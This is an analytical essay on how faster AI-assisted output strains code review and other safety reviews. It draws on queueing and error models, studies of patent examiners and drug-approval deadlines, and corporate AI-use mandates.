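# Throughput pressure from AI tools and the rigor of safety review

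## What is throughput pressure, and how can it weaken a review?

Throughput pressure is demand to pass more items through a process in the same time. It can come from a manager's target, a competitor, or a growing queue. It matters for safety because many organizations have someone check work before anyone releases or relies on it, and checking takes time. AI tools have made code, scientific papers and test results much faster to produce, while people still read at about the same speed as before.

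Suppose a software team has four reviewers who each spend ten hours a week on review, and its developers submit 100 pull requests (PRs) a week. A PR is a proposed code change that is reviewed before it goes into the shared codebase. With 40 hours in total, the reviewers can spend an average of 24 minutes on each PR. Then the developers get AI coding tools and submit 200 PRs a week. To review them all in the same 40 hours, the four reviewers can spend an average of only 12 minutes on each.

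*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that set out to double its output. It got 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that began with three engineers and had Codex, the company's coding agent, write an entire product. The team merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, and human checking became the bottleneck.

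### Terms, and four measures of rigor

Throughput is the number of finished items (code changes, papers, evaluations) that people produce in a given time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing at the evaluation group METR, warns that merging eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research. He estimates from his models that, if the new code is as good as the old, a researcher's total output has more than doubled.

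A safety review is any check meant to find harmful errors before anyone releases the work or relies on it. Examples include code review, scientific peer review, financial audits, government safety approvals, and pre-release testing of new AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, also needs such checks. It may need them most when it is automated, meaning that AI systems do most of the work of proposing, running or writing up studies. An escaped error is one that a review should have caught but didn't.

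Rigor is how thorough a review is. It has four parts that can move separately.

Coverage is the share of items that get any review. In automated review, software (often an AI model) checks the item instead of a person. Human and automated review need separate counts because a combined figure can hide a shift from one to the other. At the company with the doubling goal, the share of PRs reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

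Depth is how closely reviewers examine the items they do review. Researchers usually measure it by counting written comments, because attention leaves no record. By that measure, the shallowest review is a silent approval, where a person approves a PR without writing anything. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) illustrates why depth should be measured separately from the share of PRs reviewed. Among PRs with no detectable AI use, the share that got a review stayed near 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026, while human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate. The drop suggests shallower review but doesn't prove it, because a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say, and wordier code lowers the ratio by itself.

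A review is independent to the extent that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the author's. On Lopopolo's team, Codex wrote the code, reviewed its own changes and requested further reviews from other agents. Humans could review a pull request but didn't have to. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of errors get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they have identical blind spots, 20% still get through. Two copies of one model presumably fall somewhere between 4% and 20%, and we can't work out the figure from the number of reviews.

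People most want to know what share of errors a review catches, but this is also the hardest thing to measure because nobody can count undiscovered errors. One workaround is to test the review on bugs that surfaced later. According to *The 80% Threshold* (2026), Anthropic did this and concluded that its automated review would have caught about a third of past production bugs. That is a real gain, because those bugs had passed whatever checks were in place when they shipped. But the figure covers only escaped errors that were later found, so it is weak evidence of the share of all errors the review would catch.

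### What an organization can do about the queue

Let $N$ be the number of items that arrive each week, $c$ the share that people review, $t$ the minutes they spend on each of those, $R$ the number of reviewers and $h$ the minutes each has for review. The team keeps up only if

$$N \cdot c \cdot t \le R \cdot h$$

Before the AI tools, the example team was exactly at the limit, since 100 × 1 × 24 = 4 × 600. Doubling $N$ breaks the inequality. The team can change one of the five quantities or let the excess work pile up. Spending less time per item or skipping items directly reduces rigor. A longer queue causes delays, more reviewers cost money, and a cap on intake reduces output, but at least at first these don't reduce rigor. Whether handing review to software reduces rigor is disputed.

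1. **Let the queue grow.** The reviewers keep spending 24 minutes and clear 100 PRs a week, so the backlog grows by 100 a week. After ten weeks a new PR waits ten weeks. Nothing has become less thorough, but few teams will live with this for long, and the backlog is itself a source of throughput pressure.
2. **Add reviewers.** Eight reviewers would restore the 24 minutes. The catch is that they have to know the code. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its problem and broke how nearly everyone viewed mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Spotting that sort of thing takes someone who knows the product.
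3. **Spend less time per item.** Depth falls. The share of errors caught probably falls too, though not necessarily in proportion, since the first few minutes may find the most obvious ones.
4. **Skip some items.** Human coverage falls. If the team skips half its PRs at random, it loses about half its catches. If it skips only spelling fixes, it loses almost none.
5. **Hand review to software.** Human coverage falls, automated coverage rises, and independence is in doubt when similar models write and review. The saving in human time is also less certain than it sounds. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) looked at GitHub projects that adopted Copilot's AI reviewer, and found that maintainers afterwards reviewed about 10% more PRs, with about 14% more comments on each.
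6. **Limit what comes in.** A team can cap the size or number of PRs, or make authors do more before they submit. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through rounds of AI review first. This costs some output, and it can leave reviewers with better material.

Lopopolo makes a reasonable case for accepting less rigor. His team ran with few checks that could block a merge because, he argues, when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." He adds that this would be irresponsible in a low-throughput setting. He may well be right about an internal test version of a software product, where a follow-up fix can correct a bad change. But the argument holds only if mistakes can be reversed, and many safety reviews exist to prevent mistakes that can't be.

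Software can also make reviews more thorough while leaving the decision to a person. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced an automated reviewer, and a person still has to approve each one. Reviews became more rigorous by that measure, but the figures don't show whether the people approving the code now read it more closely or rely on the comments.

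### Two claims that are easy to run together

The worry about AI tools and safety review combines two claims. The first is that once people can produce more, they come under pressure from managers, customers or rivals to do so. The second is that producing more leads to less checking.

The claim about expectations and the claim about checking can each be true without the other. A company could raise its targets and hire enough reviewers to match, in which case only the claim about expectations holds. If nobody raises a target, but developers submit more because submitting has become easy and reviewers start to skim, only the claim about checking holds. The remedies also differ, since restraint by managers would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

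Newman and colleagues found signs of both. One developer complained that leaders "just assume that AI can do something in 40 minutes" and don't account for review. Another mentioned needing to merge three PRs a week, and interviewees thought such numbers might count for more in performance reviews. In the survey, 42% said they felt pressure to review faster more often than they did before AI-assisted coding, while 13% said less often. But interviewees also attributed that pressure to sheer volume, impatient authors, and their own wish not to hold up colleagues, all of which can arise without a manager raising a target.

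In the survey, 47% of developers said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. There was no clear change in how often a PR was merged before the respondent could review it (19% said more often, 14% less often). These developers therefore reported less thorough reviews much more clearly than missed reviews. The answers were self-reported and came from one company, where only 9% of the people contacted gave usable answers. The survey also doesn't show how many errors escaped review.

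It is hard to infer cause and effect from a survey like this. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up, but the interviews suggest this is probably because overloaded people turn to AI. One way around the problem is staggered difference-in-differences, which compares changes among early adopters of a tool with changes among those who adopt later or never.

### What safety researchers would expect

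Accident researchers described this pattern well before AI coding tools existed. *Characteristics of Patient Safety* (Woods and Cook, 1998) quotes Larry Hirschhorn, who proposed a law at a patient-safety workshop in December 1997 that every system runs as hard as it can, all the time: "As soon as there is some improvement, some new technology, we stretch it." *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) calls this the law of stretched systems. Its main example is Cordesman and Wagner's review of the Gulf War, which found that much of the equipment was supposed to ease the operators' burden, but commanders used it to ask operators to do more, faster, and in more complicated ways.

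If the law holds, the hours that AI saves will go into more output instead of giving reviewers slack. The Copilot projects fit this prediction, since contributors opened more PRs once the AI reviewer arrived. Counterexamples would be organizations that got much faster tools and kept their targets flat, or put the saved hours into checking. There is reason to be a little wary of a law about "every system" that doesn't define capacity, because any busy office can be called stretched. The testable version of the law is the prediction about where the saved hours go.

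Woods also argues against what he calls the Substitution Myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the work. This is a fair warning to anyone who plans to replace human reviewers with automated ones and expects authors to behave as before.

In *The ETTO Principle*, Erik Hollnagel (2013) argues that people and organizations practically always make an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off between the time and effort they spend preparing an activity and what they spend doing it. They can't maximize efficiency and thoroughness at once, so they are less thorough when throughput has priority. His list of everyday shortcuts includes "will be checked by someone else" and "has been checked by someone else." If an author believes the first and a reviewer believes the second, neither checks the work.

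Hollnagel doesn't think such shortcuts are wrong in themselves. In his example from Frankfurt, air traffic controllers shorten the standard phrases and save about 1.7 seconds per message. With 50 arrivals an hour and 14 messages each, saving even one second per message frees about 11 minutes of radio time every hour. People keep trading thoroughness for speed because it usually works. For code review, the principle implies that when output gets priority and reviewer hours stay fixed, reviewers spend less time on each item and lose some thoroughness. The principle would be in doubt if reviewers under such pressure caught the same share of errors with the same tools. Better tools can improve both speed and thoroughness without contradicting it, for example if an AI summary lets a reviewer find in 12 minutes what used to take 24.

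*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how a decline in rigor would unfold over time. Rasmussen pictures work as moving around in a space with three boundaries. The firm fails economically beyond the first, the workload is unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from the first boundary, and workers look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from the second. Both movements carry the work toward the third. Backup defenses don't reliably stop this, because skipping one of several has no immediate visible effect. Rasmussen saw this pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where people in separate departments had each been saving time or money and none could see how the savings combined.

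On Rasmussen's model, one would expect review to weaken gradually rather than through any single decision. If reviewers spend twelve minutes on each PR and no disaster follows, twelve minutes becomes normal, and someone tries eight. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes how the limit that an organization treats as safe creeps outward during long stretches without accidents. It also describes a hospital with no spare capacity, where staff cancelled an operation after the patient was already under anesthesia because another patient had got worse and couldn't leave the intensive care bed. A review team with every hour booked similarly has no spare time when a difficult PR arrives.

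Drift isn't inevitable in this model. Safety campaigns can counter it for as long as someone keeps them up, but Rasmussen thought it more promising to make the boundary visible to the people working near it. Cook and Rasmussen cite commercial aviation and nuclear power, where regulators are usually involved, as industries that maintain their safety margins. A review process that stayed just as rigorous for years under rising load, with nobody defending it, would be evidence against the model. A sudden, openly decided cut to review would also fit the model poorly.

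Finally, Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, may also apply. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original point that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Goodhart's Law* (Parker, Parsons and Azevedo) gives Marilyn Strathern's better-known 1997 version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A developer who must merge three PRs a week can split one change into three. If the law applies here, PR counts will rise faster than anything users would notice. Evidence against it would be that useful features and escaped errors kept their old relation to the count after managers made it a target.

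Measures of rigor can be gamed in the same way. A rule that a human must approve every PR guarantees full coverage on paper, but a tired reviewer can satisfy it by approving PRs without comment. If the rule also requires a comment, some comments will be about minor details such as variable names.

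## How many more errors get through when reviewers have less time per item?

A toy model gives a rough answer, and older studies of patent examiners, drug regulators and code inspectors offer some ways to check it. In the model, which uses invented numbers for illustration, one reviewer has 600 minutes a week and spends 30 minutes on each item, enough for 20 items. When more items arrive, the reviewer can keep the same pace and let people wait, or read faster and miss more errors.

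### Keeping the pace

The inequality in the previous section assumes that work arrives at a steady rate, but in practice it arrives in bunches. For example, five PRs might arrive on Tuesday and none on Wednesday, and the reviewer can't save Wednesday's idle hours for later. A queue therefore forms even when the reviewer has enough hours for the week's work.

In the simplest model from queueing theory, items arrive at random, at an average of $\lambda$ a week, and review times vary at random around the 30-minute average. The average time from submission to finished review, in weeks, is

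$$W = \frac{1}{20 - \lambda}$$

The wait is a quarter of a week with 16 arrivals a week, a full week with 19, and two weeks with 19.5. With 20 or more, it grows without limit. The average number of items in the system rises from 4 at 16 arrivals a week to 19 at 19 arrivals.

So about 19% more work quadruples the wait, and a team can face long delays well before AI tools double its output. More regular arrivals would shorten the delays, but waits would still climb steeply near full capacity as long as there is some randomness.

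None of this lets errors through, because the reviewer still spends 30 minutes on each item. But it is tempting to shorten the reviews, because everyone notices a PR that has waited for two weeks, while a missed error goes unnoticed until it causes a problem.

### Reading faster

Suppose the reviewer divides $T$ minutes evenly among $N$ items, and each item contains $d$ errors on average. Let the chance of catching any given error in $t$ minutes be $1 - e^{-t/k}$, where $k$ sets how slowly errors turn up. With $k = 15$, the first 15 minutes find 63% of the errors, and the next 15 find 63% of the rest, for a total of 86%. The expected number of escaped errors per week is

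$$E = N \cdot d \cdot e^{-T/(N \cdot k)}$$

With $T = 600$, $d = 0.5$ and $k = 15$, going from 20 to 40 items has these effects:

| | 20 items a week | 40 items a week |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per item | 30 | 15 |
| Errors submitted | 10 | 20 |
| Share of errors missed | 13.5% | 36.8% |
| Escaped errors | 1.35 | 7.36 |

Escaped errors rise to about 5.4 times their previous number, because twice as many errors come in and the reviewer is about 2.7 times as likely to miss each one. The load per reviewer doubled at one of the companies in the previous section, so the scenario is plausible, even if the other numbers are debatable.

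To get back to 1.35 escaped errors with the same reviewer, $d$ would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.09, which means AI-assisted authors would have to submit less than a fifth as many errors per item. Alternatively, the team could add an automated check that catches about 82% of errors. That figure assumes that the check and the reviewer miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the check would have to catch more than 82%.

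Hiring a second reviewer restores the 30 minutes per item but only reduces escaped errors to 2.7, because there are still twice as many items. Reducing them to 1.35 through more reading alone would take about 27 hours of review a week instead of 10. Not every team should aim for 1.35. If twice the output is twice as useful, 2.7 escaped errors may be acceptable, and errors per item is the better measure. The total matters more when the errors are irreversible.

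How far do these results depend on the assumptions? Quite a lot:

- **How quickly errors turn up.** If $k$ is 5, doubling the load raises escaped errors from 0.02 to 1.0, or about 40 times. If $k$ is 60, they go from 6.1 to 15.6, or 2.6 times. The multiplier is largest where review was best to begin with, so a figure like 5.4 means little without the starting number.
- **Whether a reader can find every error at all.** If half the errors don't show up however long someone reads, escaped errors rise from 5.7 to 13.7, or 2.4 times.
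- **Whether every item gets equal time.** A sensible reviewer spends one minute on a spelling fix and keeps the rest for risky changes. That would soften the effect.
- **Whether $d$ stays the same.** AI tools could make each item cleaner or sloppier, and escaped errors change in proportion.

The model also leaves out fatigue. But if items contain as many errors as before, and the reviewer spends half as long on each one and gets no better at reading them, escaped errors should at least double. The remaining empirical question is how far beyond double they rise.

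### Patent examiners who lose time when they are promoted

For decades, the U.S. Patent Office has given its examiners fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade, and it enforces the hours through a quota. This is close to an experiment on review time. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study what happens when the same person has less time for the same job.

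Each promotion cuts an examiner's allotted hours by about 10 to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours per application and an examiner at GS-14 gets 23.4. In compound tools, one of the simplest, the hours fall from 19.7 to 10.2. The skill examiners gain as they are promoted might make up for some of the lost time, which is presumably the reason for the policy.

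The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner must grant it unless they can find and write down a reason to refuse. Examiners who are short of time are therefore likely to grant patents they should have refused. Code review has a similar bias, because reviewers usually approve code when they find nothing wrong with it.

Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 individual patent examiners through their promotions. Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would have been misleading, because the people who stay and get promoted may have been more generous all along. The main analysis covers about 1.16 million applications, which supervisors mostly assigned at random within each technical group. Grant rates rose with every promotion. By GS-14, when examiners had roughly half as much time per application as at GS-7, their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher.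 The rise was 10.3 points when the analysis also controlled for years of experience.

These are large changes. Examiners granted 68% of applications overall, which leaves only 32 refusals per hundred.

Senior examiners could also grant more applications for other reasons. Grant rates eventually fell between promotions, which is evidence against examiners getting lazier, or better at recognizing good applications, over the years. Examiners who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more had grant rates over 5 percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. Higher pay is also an unlikely explanation, because raises within a grade didn't come with a steady rise in grants. Loss of supervision is a more serious concern, since the last two promotions let examiners sign off on more of their own work, but it can't explain the rises at earlier promotions, where supervision stayed the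 same.

It is hard to tell whether the extra patents were mistakes, because nobody has a complete list of invalid patents. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness. They also looked at inventions whose owners had applied for patents in Europe and Japan, where the standards are similar and the offices spend more on each application. After examiners lost time, the inventions they approved were less likely to have received patents there too. This evidence is indirect, but it would be surprising for all of these measures to move this way if the extra patents were just as good.

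The obviousness result also suggests that some errors are harder to find than others, which the model doesn't account for. To reject an application as obvious, an examiner often has to combine several earlier documents, which takes longer than finding a single document that already describes the invention. Reviewers with less time may therefore be especially likely to miss errors that depend on how several things fit together. The AI-written fix that broke how people viewed mail, described in the previous section, was an error of this type.

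Halving the time per item in the model lowers the number of errors caught per item by 27%. By comparison, if refusals fell from, say, 42 to 32 per hundred applications, that would be a drop of 24%. At the higher estimate, from 51 to 32, it would be 37%. The figures are similar partly by luck, because $k = 15$ is an arbitrary choice and not every refusal is correct. But they do suggest that the model doesn't greatly overstate what is lost when people have half the time.

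IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports the researchers' estimate that doubling examination time would lower the patent office's grant rate by 19 percentage points. This figure is the top of their range and assumes that adding time has the opposite effect of removing it. That assumption is plausible, but the study did not observe any examiners whose hours were doubled.

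### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug approval is closer to a safety review in the ordinary sense, but the evidence is more disputed. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs until 1992, when Congress let it collect fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest, later cut to ten. The agency had to meet these deadlines for nine drugs in ten or risk losing fee money. In 2008, company fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA was spending on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

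In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first checked whether the deadlines changed when approvals happened, using 1,034 drugs approved from 1950 to 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its month-six peak. Drugs submitted before the deadlines took effect showed no such peak.

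They then looked at what later happened to 337 drugs submitted from 1993 to 2006, comparing those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at any other time. For the deadline drugs, the odds of later getting a new black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label, were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of being withdrawn from the market for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. These drugs also had more safety alerts.

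The estimates are imprecise. The reported standard errors imply a 95% range of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Even if the analysis is right, it is much stronger evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of time per item, because a drug approved in month ten has been under review for longer than one approved in month five. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the problems arise at the end of the review, when staff settle the label's wording and may consult outside advisers. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about rushing labels to meet deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs approved near a deadline were less likely to have gone to an advisory committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

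An alternative explanation is that the deadline drugs were riskier all along, because easy drugs get approved early while doubtful ones wait until the deadline forces a decision. The study controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's record of earlier approvals. It also repeated the analysis on matched sets of similar drugs. Deadline approvals did not have significantly fewer safety problems in any of these checks, but the paper acknowledges that it can't rule out unmeasured differences.

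The FDA's economists have disputed this research from the start. After Carpenter and two other colleagues published an earlier version in 2008, the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and others wrote to challenge it. Carpenter's team replied with a revised analysis that still found the link, KFF Health News reported that July. An FDA spokesperson said the agency hadn't yet had a chance to review the new analysis.

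Nardinelli also co-wrote *Time Enough for Safety*, a response to the 2012 paper, with Schick and Lanthier. They argue that the 2012 paper leaves out obvious confounding variables and relies on data with several clear errors. When they corrected the data and added plausible confounders, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant.

This should considerably lower confidence in the odds ratios. Safety withdrawals are rare, so correcting a few entries in a set of 337 drugs can change the result. But a nonsignificant result in such a small sample doesn't show that deadlines are harmless, either. The FDA's economists had an interest in defending the agency's reviews, but that doesn't show they were wrong about the data errors.

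Evidence from a different kind of deadline, the end of the year, avoids some of these problems. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that drug regulators approve far more drugs in December than in other months. December had 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% across the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Cohen, Gurun and Li know of no country that formally judges its regulators on year-end output, and the FDA's own reporting year ends in September. They think regulators just want to finish pending work before the new year.

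In both the U.S. and EU data, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The EU estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the U.S. estimate falls just short. In the United States, when December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reported adverse effects. This comparison is closer to throughput pressure than the legal deadlines are, because it concerns how many drugs regulators approve in the same month.

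Cohen and colleagues also checked whether the December drugs were simply harder cases. The drugs were no more novel than others, and the result held after controlling for disease, market size and priority status. Applications with an expected December decision showed no extra adverse effects, which suggests that companies were not timing risky applications to come due that month.

Adverse-effect reports are a rough measure because they depend on how many people take a drug and who reports problems. More adverse effects also don't prove that patients were worse off overall. If regulators are normally too cautious, rushed December approvals might include some drugs that people badly need, a benefit the study couldn't measure. But the paper points out that even an overcautious regulator would have no good reason to relax only at the end of the year.

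### How fast people read code

Code inspectors are the closest match to the reviewer in the model, though the studies of them have weaker designs. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* presents data from a software vendor. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when they had more code to read at once. The article recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time, with a maximum of 400, at a speed below 500 lines an hour.

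Conley quotes a more specific result in a blog post about the study. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour were better than average at finding defects. When reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

If each item in the model is 200 lines long, a reviewer who spends 30 minutes per item reads 400 lines an hour, at the edge of the better range. At 15 minutes per item, the reviewer reads 800 lines an hour, well above the 450 at which results were usually poor.

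This is limited evidence that faster reviewers miss more defects, because the study counts only the defects they found and the total is unknown. People read clean, simple code faster, and it has fewer defects per line. That alone could explain a good part of the pattern, even if reviewers missed nothing. A better study would give the same code to different reviewers and vary how much time they have.

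As Conley summarizes the study, reviewers find defects at a steady rate for about an hour, after which the rate drops. Conley finds this odd, since one would expect the rate to depend on the code's quality and the reviewer's experience. If this is true, short reviews don't have the model's diminishing returns, and halving a 30-minute review would halve the number of errors caught. Starting from the same 86% catch rate, the reviewer with 40 items would then let about 11.4 errors through each week instead of 7.4.

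But a starting catch rate of 86% is probably high. In the course data used in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), developers who reviewed their own designs found 53% of the defects they had introduced while designing. If a 30-minute review in the model also catches 53%, then $k$ is about 40, and doubling the load raises escaped errors from 4.7 to 13.7, or 2.9 times. To bring escaped errors back to 4.7, $d$ would have to fall to about 0.17, or an independent automated check would have to catch about 66% of errors.

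Self-review in a course differs from reviewing a colleague's PR, so 2.9 isn't a forecast, but it seems a more reasonable guess than 5.4 for a team whose reviews already miss a lot. Such a team would see a smaller relative increase in missed errors, but it lets more errors through both before and after the load doubles.

### Where time mattered less than expected

Priority drugs, which the FDA aimed to review in six months instead of ten or twelve, had almost the same odds of a safety withdrawal as other drugs in the data that Carpenter and colleagues used (odds ratio 0.97). The odds ratio for black-box warnings was 1.54, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no difference. This suggests that the length of the review isn't what matters most. A short deadline may do little harm if the agency assigns enough people to the review.

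Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found more serious safety problems among priority drugs and among drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval. Other easily measured information from the FDA's review generally didn't predict which drugs would later have these problems. Schick and colleagues conclude that the problems don't seem to be visible before a drug goes on sale, so reviewers might not be able to avoid them with current data.

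This is the version of the model in which some errors can't be found by reading. Software has errors like that too, such as a bug that appears only when a million people use a product at once. Extra reading time won't catch them, but a gradual release might. The FDA study doesn't show that careful reading is useless, because how carefully someone read the file is hard to measure.

Experience can also partly make up for having less time per item. The patent examiners who stayed at GS-14 became stricter again without getting more hours, perhaps because they got better at building a case for rejection. But they regained only part of their earlier strictness, and that took years, while AI tools can double a reviewer's load much faster.

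## Do organizations raise output targets once AI speeds up the work?

Some organizations do raise output targets once AI speeds up the work, and a few have said so openly. But the best-known corporate mandates require employees to use AI, not to produce more. Expectations can also rise without any announcement, as people do more and everyone gets used to it.

### Orders to use AI, and orders to produce more

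In March 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that using AI effectively was now "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify." *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can't do jobs* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he planned to add questions about AI use to performance reviews and to require teams to show why AI couldn't do the work before they could hire. These rules don't set an output target, but the hiring rule could make it harder to add reviewers as the number of pull requests grows.

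Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gave engineers until the end of the week to start using AI coding assistants. He then held a Saturday meeting for those who hadn't, and the company fired some who had no good excuse. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* that AI was writing about a third of the company's code at the time, and that Armstrong wanted half by the end of the quarter. A company could meet that goal without producing more code.

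Amazon engineers told the New York Times that AI was technically optional, but that they needed it to meet output goals that affected their performance reviews, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. This makes the pressure to use AI hard to separate from the pressure to produce more.

In October 2026, Amazon published a memo on what it expects of its engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). Its revised guideline puts outcomes ahead of the choice of tools, but the memo also defends counting things like AI use and code changes. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) quotes the memo's admission that everyone knows "how deeply flawed these metrics are." Amazon's leaders kept the metrics because these had tracked real results fairly well, and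 warned that people who weren't adopting AI or increasing their output numbers were falling behind.

The memo doesn't say whether managers use these numbers in formal reviews, but employees may treat them as targets anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had an internal leaderboard for AI use until earlier that year, and that some employees worried managers were watching it despite assurances to the contrary. Some had AI agents do pointless tasks to climb the rankings, as Goodhart's law would predict.

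By one executive's account, the cybersecurity company Mimecast comes closer to an output target that assumes AI will save employees time. Tim Seamans, its vice president of AI acceleration, told Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, that employees get no credit for saving time. Their bonuses depend partly on company-wide targets that don't require AI but are "almost unachievable" unless people rethink their work around it.

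It's hard to say how often organizations raise output targets once AI speeds up the work. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 developers by the technology firm Adaptavist. In it, 58% said AI use was becoming a formal performance metric, and 52% said they used AI more than necessary to meet their employer's expectations. These figures are about pressure to use AI tools, so they are only weak evidence about output targets.

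A quota for using AI can also take up some of the time AI saves. A large medical-device company in China required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month, and threatened to fine those who repeatedly fell short. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, analyzed the text of the queries and found that 31% were repeated, personal or unrelated to work. Activity surged near the end of each month, and 95% of the employees who used the assistant stopped at 220 queries or fewer.

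Headquarters cut the quota to 100 after three months because branches said it was too demanding. Some branches told employees immediately, others later, and 15 kept enforcing the old quota for the rest of the year. This let Gong and colleagues compare employees under the two quotas in the same month. The lower quota reduced queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%, which suggests that people had been wasting time on the old quota.

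The original quota got people to try the tool. Fewer than 15% of employees had used it before the mandate, and another 31% tried it in the following month. The company also relaxed a target within months when employees complained, which shows that targets don't always go up.

### When people speed up without being told to

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of UC Berkeley studied a 200-person technology company from April to December 2025. Ye regularly watched employees work, and the study included more than 40 interviews. Ye told Counts in an interview that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours, often without being asked. They sent prompts during lunch and in the evening. A blog post by Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' observation that people revived long-deferred tasks because AI could "handle them" in the background.

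Ye also saw people run AI processes in the background while they reviewed code. A reviewer who does this might spend as many minutes on a PR as before but pay less attention to it. The model in the previous section wouldn't reflect this because it only counts minutes.

Ye describes a cycle in which people produce more, the extra effort becomes the standard, and the new standard pushes them to produce still more. The evidence is better for the first step than for the rest. Ye saw people take on extra work but describes the reset in expectations as something that can happen gradually. The study also covers only one company and has no comparison group without AI.

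Interviews with system administrators in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) suggest how a faster pace might become the standard. The administrators described jobs that used to take days and now took minutes. They judged themselves against the faster pace even when they worked by hand, and colleagues who didn't use AI risked looking slow. Careful review could suffer from the same comparison, because reading code closely is still slow manual work.

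Managers sometimes expect faster work because of AI. One software professional in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) said "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster" and that they were assigning more work with less time to do it. Another had taken over data science work after layoffs attributed to AI. But two others said AI had never made their jobs harder.

### The productivity pressure paradox

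*Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on what happens if managers raise expectations before people have learned to use the tools. The researchers interviewed 54 developers at a large multinational software company, chosen as 27 pairs. The two developers in each pair had the same team, role and main programming language, but one used the AI assistant GitHub Copilot much more than the other. Over eight weeks, the frequent users used it on a median of 33 days and the infrequent users on 5.5.

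Many of the developers said managers expected more from them because they had AI tools. One predicted that "the bar is gonna be raised every year," whether or not the tools had made people more productive. Some said deadlines left them little time to experiment, so they went back to the methods they knew.

Miller and colleagues describe a "productivity pressure paradox" in which managers expect AI to make developers faster and tighten their deadlines. The developers then have no time to learn the tools, so they don't get faster. To meet the deadlines, they might spend less time on less visible work, such as review. This is a guess, because the interviews were about how developers adopt AI rather than how they check code.

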